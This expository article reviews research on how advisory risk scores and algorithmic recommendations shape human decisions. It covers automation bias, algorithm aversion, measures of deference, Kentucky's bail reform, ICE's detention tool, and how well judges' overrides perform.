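# How advisory scores and AI recommendations shape the decisions people make

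## What makes a score advisory, and how deference to it is measured

An advisory score is an automated number, grade or category that an institution provides to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Judges receive such scores when they set bail, caseworkers when they screen reports of child abuse, and doctors when they read scans. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how much of the decision remains with the person in practice. Much of the difficulty is in telling whether the person followed the score or reached the same decision independently.

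Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, offer a simple example of an advisory score. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the arrested person may leave on a signature bond, a signed promise to return for trial, or must first deposit cash with the court. In an experiment that began in 2017, court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment in about half of the cases. The assessment is a set of risk scores that a formula computes from age and criminal history: a six-point score for missing a court date, another for a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent crime. A second formula turned those scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The judge also had a police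 officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

### From prediction to binding rule

The Dane County printout combined a prediction about what will happen, such as a high risk that a person will miss court, with a recommendation about what to do. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk justifies cash bail. Data cannot determine that threshold, so two counties could have identical scores and make opposite recommendations.

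Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, extends this distinction to four levels of algorithmic involvement: no algorithm, a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome. Only the middle two are advisory. Research showing that an algorithm would outperform judges compares the first level with the last, although institutions usually adopt something in between. Studies of the middle levels have tended to treat prediction and recommendation as one package. Albright separates them and estimates that in Kentucky, where judges already had the predictions, adding a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

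The last boundary on this range is less firm than it looks, because it depends on how much effort an override takes. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or changes the score. A recommendation that a decision-maker can override with one stroke of a pen is plainly advice, but the same recommendation starts to work like a rule with exceptions when an override requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature.

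### How advice moves a decision

Suppose the Dane County judge leans towards a signature bond and the printout recommends cash. The printout may inform the judge by drawing attention to missed court dates the judge had overlooked, which is the effect designers usually intend. It may also anchor the judge, because a number seen first pulls later judgements towards itself whether or not it adds any information. Finally, accepting the recommendation saves the judge the effort of checking it.

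The remaining reasons to defer come from the institution and can apply even to someone who doesn't believe the score. A justification burden is the extra explanation, paperwork or approval that an institution requires of someone who departs from the advice. Institutional risk is the blame, discipline, audit or legal liability that may follow a departure, especially when the outcome is bad. Cover, conversely, is the protection a person gains by having followed the advice. In Albright's model of bail decisions, when a released defendant commits a crime, the judge shares the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if it favored release, but bears the blame alone if it opposed release.

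Deference is the extent to which a decision follows advice because the advice was given. It is not always a mistake, since a judge who follows a score after learning something true from it has also deferred, and it does not require trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, point out that a person may have to rely on a system they have little trust in. A survey asking caseworkers whether they trust their tool would miss deference by those who think the tool is wrong but follow it to stay out of trouble.

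### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on automated output too much. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, examined whether cockpit aids created new errors while removing old ones. They separated omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it.

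Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when a gauge or map position needed a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could err and that the gauges could not. On six events for which the aid gave no prompt, they missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students who had no aid. On six events for which the prompt was wrong, they followed it 3.92 times on average, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, because the students thought it was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Despite these errors, the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

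Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. Later reviews mostly agreed, but people still preferred human forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* and traced it partly to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In several of their five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Participants who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The pattern persisted in a study where the human alternative was a stranger rather than the participant, so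 pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it.

### Why agreement does not show deference

The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the advice for whatever reason, is the easiest thing to count, but it is easy to misread because people can match advice without being influenced by it. Suppose a caseworker and a tool each answer yes-or-no cases correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the caseworker never sees the tool's answers. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so the caseworker and the tool agree in 82% of cases.

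The caseworker's and the tool's errors are probably not independent, since both draw on much the same file and some cases are hard for both. They would agree 80% of the time if their errors never fell on the same case, and every time if their errors always did. With two parties this accurate, any agreement rate from 80% to 100% is possible without any influence. A low rate doesn't rule out influence either. A caseworker who would have matched the tool in half of all cases without its advice, and now matches it in 60%, has shifted considerably toward it.

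Measuring deference requires knowing how often decisions would have matched the advice if the decision-maker had not seen it. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this rate. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, staff calculated the scores for every case, and the judge received the printout only for even-numbered cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases without a printout and in 75.5% of the 948 cases with one. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which added 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. That is a net shift in a little under a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

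The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, about three-quarters of cases, which fits Imai and colleagues' finding of little overall effect. The printout seems to have changed which people had to post cash more than how many, so the totals alone would have hidden even this effect.

Random assignment also has weaknesses. A judge who reads the printout in half of all cases may learn its logic and apply it to the other half, which would make the measured gap too small. The Dane County trial also delivered the scores and recommendation together, so it cannot show which of them influenced the judge, or how. A related trial in Utah, the source of the data in *Triage Score* (2026), randomised by defendant, so that a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Judges there worked from paper files without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the materials the judges had read.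 This removes much of the doubt about what else could have influenced a decision.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can also measure deference by planting errors in the advice. A competent person working alone would usually depart from wrong advice, so agreement with it is stronger evidence of deference. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, relies partly on such evidence. It describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated output combined with discounting of contradictory information, and reports evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

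*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong, but the screen labeled every figure as coming from an AI. Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click. The others also had to enter the correct value, so they had to do slightly more to justify a rejection.

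Bengio and colleagues report that workers who had to supply the corrected value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Their summary omits that these workers also raised fewer false alarms and were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), though the difference in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The added effort made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect figures, a tendency Beck and colleagues call weak. On this task, the increase in missed errors and the reduction in false alarms roughly cancelled out.

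Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect. This last result seems to conflict with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

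To measure deference, planted errors have to be ones that people could catch unaided. In this experiment, workers caught 82% of the misspelt or mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Many who accepted the harder errors may have lacked that understanding, but we can't tell how many because no group worked without AI figures.

### The switch rate

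The third measure compares a person's answers before and after they see the advice. The switch rate is the share of people who abandon their first answer after seeing contrary advice, although many studies divide by all decisions, including those where the advice agreed. For numerical answers, the equivalent is the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree of movement towards the AI's answer. It is usually calculated as the change in the person's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after seeing 60 has given the advice a weight of one half.

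Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It lets researchers distinguish useful switches, where a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, from harmful ones, where a person abandons a correct answer for wrong advice. People may be poor at telling which kind of switch they are making. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen found that lay participants predicting bail and loan outcomes mostly became more accurate with a risk score, but did not adjust their reliance to how well the score performed.

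Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the procedure to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of nine countries, limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct. Each participant did ten rounds, some without advice as a control.

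| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed first answer (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed first answer (comparison of conditions) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues give two different sets of switch rates, but in both the cadets changed their minds much less often than the public. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine made almost no difference to them, and the public responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser.

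The last two rows of the table should be read with caution. The cadets completed about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the percentages are based on 516, so they appear to include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. For that reason, the figures of 44% and 45% probably overstate what Kahn and colleagues label algorithm aversion. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. In a model restricted to rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

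It is less certain whether military training produced that gap. The cadets were already much better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft against 52% for the public, who were barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time.

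The procedure also changes the situation it measures. A caseworker who sees the score on opening a file has no earlier judgement to abandon, so a switch rate cannot capture how the score anchors the decision. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft on a screen faced no inquiry, and nearly all of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants or online workers, who have no superior to answer to and no need to protect themselves from blame.

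## Bail judges in Kentucky: what a recommendation adds to a risk score

Kentucky introduced its risk scores and recommendations at different times, whereas Dane County introduced them together. Kentucky judges already had a risk rating for each defendant when the state legislature attached a recommendation to it in June 2011. The formula behind the rating stayed the same. Albright used this sequence to estimate what the recommendation added.

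### The bail call before and after June 2011

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. After an arrest, an officer from the state's pretrial services agency interviews the defendant in jail, fills in a risk checklist and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line and before a prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls from the agency's website, in which the officer gave the defendant's name, age, risk information and charges, and described the incident from the police report.

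*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who lack the money cannot pay an agent to post bail for them.

From March 2011 to June 2013 the checklist had twelve yes-or-no questions, and the officer added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A past conviction for escape added three. Four other answers added two points each: no verified local address for the past year, a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. The remaining six, including a felony conviction and the lack of any verified means of support, added one each. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as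 high.

The officer told the judge only the defendant's risk level, not the score. Someone with a pending case, no verified address, an old misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13, and the officer would describe that person as a moderate risk. One additional felony conviction would raise the score to 14 and change the description to high risk.

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in Kentucky's jail and prison population. It recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and it made no recommendation for high-risk ones. It also required officers and judges to include the risk band in their call, which had previously been optional. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody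 oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Following the recommendation would still have required a large change. About 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate band, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright estimates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14, based on how many people it wanted out of jail.

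### How cover changes a decision

Albright models the judge as someone who compares two expected costs, both of them damage to the judge's reputation. Requiring money may keep the defendant in jail, and the judge pays some price for that. Release without money may end in misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and the judge then pays a much higher price because the decision looks like a mistake. The judge requires money when

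chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose, for illustration, that detaining a defendant carries a loss of 1 for the judge and that money bail leads to detention half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. The judge puts this defendant's chance of misconduct at 10%. If misconduct after release carries a loss of 6, release has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the judge requires money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the judge would be blamed less for an error after following the recommendation, and this lowers the loss from an error to 4, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4. The judge then releases the defendant, while still putting the risk at 10%.

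Cover changes this judge's decision only for defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 8.3% and 12.5%. With an error cost of 6, the judge releases anyone whose chance is below 0.5/6, or 8.3%, and sets money bail for everyone else. With cover, the error cost falls to 4 and the limit rises to 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

Albright's direct evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly that the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case supports the idea that departing from an assessment attracts blame. But it fits badly with the model's assumption that a defendant's misconduct does not hurt a judge who required money, because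 requiring it then looks correct. The Milwaukee court had required money, and critics complained that it required too little.

### Testing cover against information

If a recommendation works only by informing judges about risk, House Bill 463 should not have changed their decisions. The recommendation followed mechanically from the risk band, so a judge who knew the band learned nothing more about the defendant from it. If a recommendation protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

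Albright tested these predictions on the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. Under another part of the bill, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That change could have altered the mix of defendants by itself, so Albright excluded the offenses it affected.

The first comparison is a difference-in-differences design with high-risk defendants as the control group, because anything else that changed in Kentucky's courts that summer should have affected them too. Relative to that group, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but that comparison covers less than three months because the checklist had changed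 in March 2011.

A second comparison is limited to defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. People who score 13 and people who score 14 are nearly alike, but the recommendation applies only to those who score 13. After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be granted release without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because a score of 13 also carries a milder label and people who score 14 more often have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

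Part of the 6.2 points could come from a second change to the call. The law also made it compulsory to tell judges the risk band, so some judges may have been hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time after June 2011. Albright estimated how often judges had heard the band before the law by using the gap at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the band changes but the recommendation does not. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the band matters only when a judge hears it, judges were hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

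At the upper boundary, the 6.2 points could include a fifth of the label's effect. The label's effect there should be no more than 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the estimate of a 30–40% rise for marginal cases. This range allows for what the label might have contributed, but it treats each measured gap as exact. The true uncertainty is wider, because the gaps from before the law are based on less than three months of cases and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant.

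Albright's other check does not depend on this arithmetic. It covers the roughly 7% of cases in which people faced only misdemeanor charges and scored zero, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without being given the label. Before the law, judges released 66% of these people without money bail, which means about a third of the lowest-risk people in the system had faced it. After the law, judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to release them without money bail. It is hard to see what judges could have learned about these defendants from the recommendation.

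Together, the comparisons make a good case that the recommendation did more than convey risk. They are weaker evidence that it gave judges cover from blame. A judge might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because it made release the default and money bail the choice that needed a reason. Either would produce the same rise, and court records don't show what a judge was afraid of. Albright therefore describes the results as consistent with reduced liability. Surveys about whom people would blame measure cover more directly.

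### Why judges still overrode most recommendations

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), writing for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, studied the same reform and found it disappointing. They calculate that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

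Much of the apparent conflict with Albright comes from measuring different outcomes. Albright counts first bail decisions that require no money, while the 63% and 67% figures are the shares of defendants released before trial, including those who paid bail. Before the law, judges required no money bail from about 31 in every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, but 63 were released. The other 32 must have paid or had their terms changed later, since a Kentucky judge can revise bail that a defendant has not posted within 24 hours.

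If judges spare 15 more people in every 100 from money bail, these figures suggest that nearly half of those 15 would have got out anyway, so the number released should rise by about eight. The two studies use different samples, so this calculation is rough, but it brings the expected rise much closer to the four percentage points that Stevenson and Doleac report. The rest of the gap would make sense if judges mostly spared people who could have afforded to pay.

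The high override rate does not rule out deference, so it is also compatible with Albright's finding. Some Kentucky judges granted release without money to more than 70% of these defendants, and others to almost none. In Albright's model, the strict judges could be those who most fear an error. If a judge's penalty for an error is 18 and the cover from a recommendation removes a third of it, the expected penalty for releasing someone with a 10% risk falls from 1.8 to 1.2, still far above the 0.5 penalty for setting money bail.

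Stevenson and Doleac connect that fear to elections. Kentucky's circuit judges, who try felonies, run for eight-year terms. Voters are commonly thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but to hardly notice when a judge needlessly detains someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that risk scores could give judges "political cover" for leniency, but only if the judges already prefer to be lenient. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and the two governors in office around that time both championed the reform. However, the reform was much broader than a recommendation, so the contrast cannot show how much the way judges are selected mattered.

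Letting judges override a recommendation with a few words also leaves room for bias. The Intercept describes 2019 research that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

The gains did not last. Stevenson and Doleac report that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the law. The Intercept reports a smaller decline, with more than half of the initial improvement gone by the start of 2016. The two accounts may use different measures, since the share of people released and the share spared money bail can change independently. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the estimates cover the recommendation's first two years.

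Why the effect faded is unclear. The recommendation may have protected judges from blame less as time passed. In the summer of 2011, a judge could point out that the legislature had just asked for more releases. Once most judges were overriding the recommendation most of the time, a judge who followed it would have found it harder to claim, if a release went badly, that the law had left no choice.

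### When advice is costly to depart from

A recommendation gives judges cover when they follow it and turn out to be wrong. An institution can also penalize errors more heavily when they go against the advice, for instance by auditing departures that end badly. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out how such a penalty affects decisions and how the algorithm's designer should respond.

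In the model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge, these are detention and release. The judge has information the algorithm lacks from hearing the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on a large record of past cases that the judge doesn't have. The judge and the algorithm's designer both want to avoid detaining someone harmless and releasing someone who reoffends or fails to appear. Their aims differ only because either error is worse for the judge when it goes against the recommendation.

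Suppose the algorithm's designer assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly detaining someone and a loss of 4 to wrongly releasing someone. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the algorithm recommends detention, and wrongly releasing someone against that advice adds a penalty of 5, the limit drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A judge who has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the risk at 15% will detain the defendant, although release would be better by the designer's own losses.

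What the judge learned in the courtroom is then wasted, and the waste grows with the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when there is a penalty, in some situations every possible way of issuing recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving the judge no advice. Advice cannot harm a fully rational judge who faces no penalty, because that judge gives it the weight it deserves. The penalty does the most damage in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the facts expects no error and so does not fear being punished for one.

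Their main advice to designers is to issue a recommendation less often if judges face a penalty for departing from it. Each recommendation to detain exposes the judge to that penalty, so the designer should recommend detention only when the algorithm's evidence is strong, and recommend release in some borderline cases that would otherwise have received a recommendation to detain. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the decision the algorithm should make if it were deciding alone.

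In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each receive a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and release turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining someone are equally bad and there is no penalty, the algorithm should recommend detention in half of all cases. If a penalty makes a wrong release against the advice three times as bad for the judge, that share falls to about 44%. However large the penalty, the share never falls below a third. The general proof covers only small penalties, and it assumes that the judge's private evidence and the algorithm's are independent given the information they share.

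Designers can also withhold a recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, which frees the judge from the penalty in cases where courtroom knowledge is likely to matter most. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if such a neutral response carries no penalty, some recommendation rule that includes this option will always do at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone.

Kentucky doesn't fit McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which assumes that the designer and the judge agree about how bad each error is. Under that assumption, anything that pushes the judge towards the recommendation beyond its information value is a distortion. But Kentucky's legislature wanted far more releases than judges were granting, and it intended the law to push them. Albright notes that where the designer and the judge disagree, a recommendation may bring the judge's incentives closer to the public's. Whether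 it did so in Kentucky depends on whether the legislature or the judges were right about how bad each error is, and partly on how accurate judges' overrides are.

The model also allows the penalty to differ between the two recommendations, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect that it does. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release will rarely be criticized, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released, but a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain can be blamed if that person commits a crime. If institutional risk drives deference, people should override recommendations to release far more readily than recommendations to detain.

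### Removing the release recommendation in immigration detention

Decisions at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fit that expectation closely. Its officers decide whether to detain or release people who may face deportation. They use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates a person's danger to the public and flight risk as low, medium or high and then recommends what to do. Officers and their supervisors can accept or override the recommendation. ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017, according to a court filing from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020).

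*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) examines the second change. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. From that date it could recommend only detention or referral, and ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman compares decisions made shortly before and shortly after the change. The share of people ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. A gradual hardening of policy over 2017 would not by itself produce a sudden drop on that day.

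Before the change, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterward, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, even though the tool was recommending detention for many more people. Supervisors countered even that small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges have overridden recommendations to detain so rarely, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may be the reason. A supervisor can reverse an ICE officer's decision immediately, whereas a Kentucky judge answers to voters every few years.

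Paperwork seems a less likely explanation. A later audit by government inspectors, reported by the trade publication HSToday, found that in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining, or about 3%. The auditors examined 266 of those releases and judged that 190 lacked sufficient justification. The office that had overseen the tool's use had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given its job to anyone else. Officers could evidently release someone with little justification, yet they rarely released people the tool recommended detaining. Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the tool, because the law requires ICE to detain certain people whatever an officer thinks.

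The fall in release rates resembles Albright's result, but it is weaker evidence of what recommendations do, because ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores when it removed the release recommendation. If an officer detained someone in late June but would have released them in May, the officer may have been responding to a different score, the missing recommendation, or both. Kentucky's formula had stayed the same, so Albright could compare defendants who had the same score with and without a recommendation. Hausman could not make that comparison, and acknowledges being unable to measure how much each change contributed.

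## Judges who override risk scores: blame, strategy and accuracy

Pressure to follow the score does harm if judges' overrides mostly correct the algorithm's mistakes, because it keeps judges from using what they know. But it improves decisions if the overrides mostly introduce new mistakes, whatever the judge's motive for deferring.

### Why overrides are hard to grade

A court learns whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants. The judge also releases 80, but detains ten of the people the algorithm would have released and frees ten others instead. Nobody can tell whether the swap was a good one, because only the ten freed people had a chance to misbehave. Comparing the ten detained people with released people who had the same scores doesn't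 solve the problem, because the judge may have had a good reason for detaining them, based on information the algorithm didn't have.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges work rotating shifts, so the assignment of judges to people arrested at the same time and place is close to random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

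The method starts with everyone whose risk score falls below some cut-off. If a judge released all of these people, the group's misconduct rate could be observed directly. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommends releasing, who make up a little over 80% of the total. Repeating this at other cut-offs shows how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release, at any release rate the judges chose.

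The researchers then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the judge's results with those of releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores. This separates accuracy from leniency. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but detains people starting with the highest scores, will have exactly the algorithm's misconduct rate, and a judge can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently.

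### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of cases. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video link and took less than five minutes.

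Judges responded to the recommendation, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detention. But they overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The pattern was the reverse at ICE, and fear of blame should have made these judges reluctant to free people the algorithm recommended detaining. However, some of the 54% may have been unintended, because the study counts defendants who paid money bail as released. A judge who set bail high, expecting the defendant to stay in jail, would count as overriding the recommendation if the defendant paid.

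The misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Using the algorithm alone, at the same release rates, would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

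Judges can do worse than a lottery if the people they detain are safer, on average, than the people they release. The estimates imply that this happened in this city, where 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have missed court or been arrested again if released. The 9% is imprecise, because the 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0 point, and moving it by one point moves the 9% by about six. The finding on chance is also less secure than the finding on the algorithm, because the 69% has a standard error of 14.1 points and the 90% has one of 6.1.

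Both results depend on extending the line to people whom judges detained. If the researchers had instead allowed for the best and worst cases among all detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line does not have to extend far, because at most of the cut-offs some judges released nearly everyone. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, the share was still at least 87%.

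### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, though they overrode its recommendations about as often as the other judges and had similar experience and party affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second half, so the differences are not just luck.

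The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, and the two imitations performed almost equally well. The better judges did better than their imitation, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it.

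The weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or imposed drug and alcohol conditions. The method assumes that release conditions don't affect how defendants behave after release. If supervision reduces misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release.

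After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to news that carries little information about the next defendant. Fear of blame would produce the same drop, since any judge who has just seen such a case knows that a bad release can draw public criticism. Despite the extra detentions, misconduct among the people still released did not detectably fall.

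These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the "high-skill" group is defined loosely. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of being worse still counts as high-skill. Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would also be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones.

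### When only misconduct counts

A "better" decision in this study means less misconduct for a given number of releases. This definition fits the city's law, under which bail judges are to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Other definitions of misconduct hardly change the result. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

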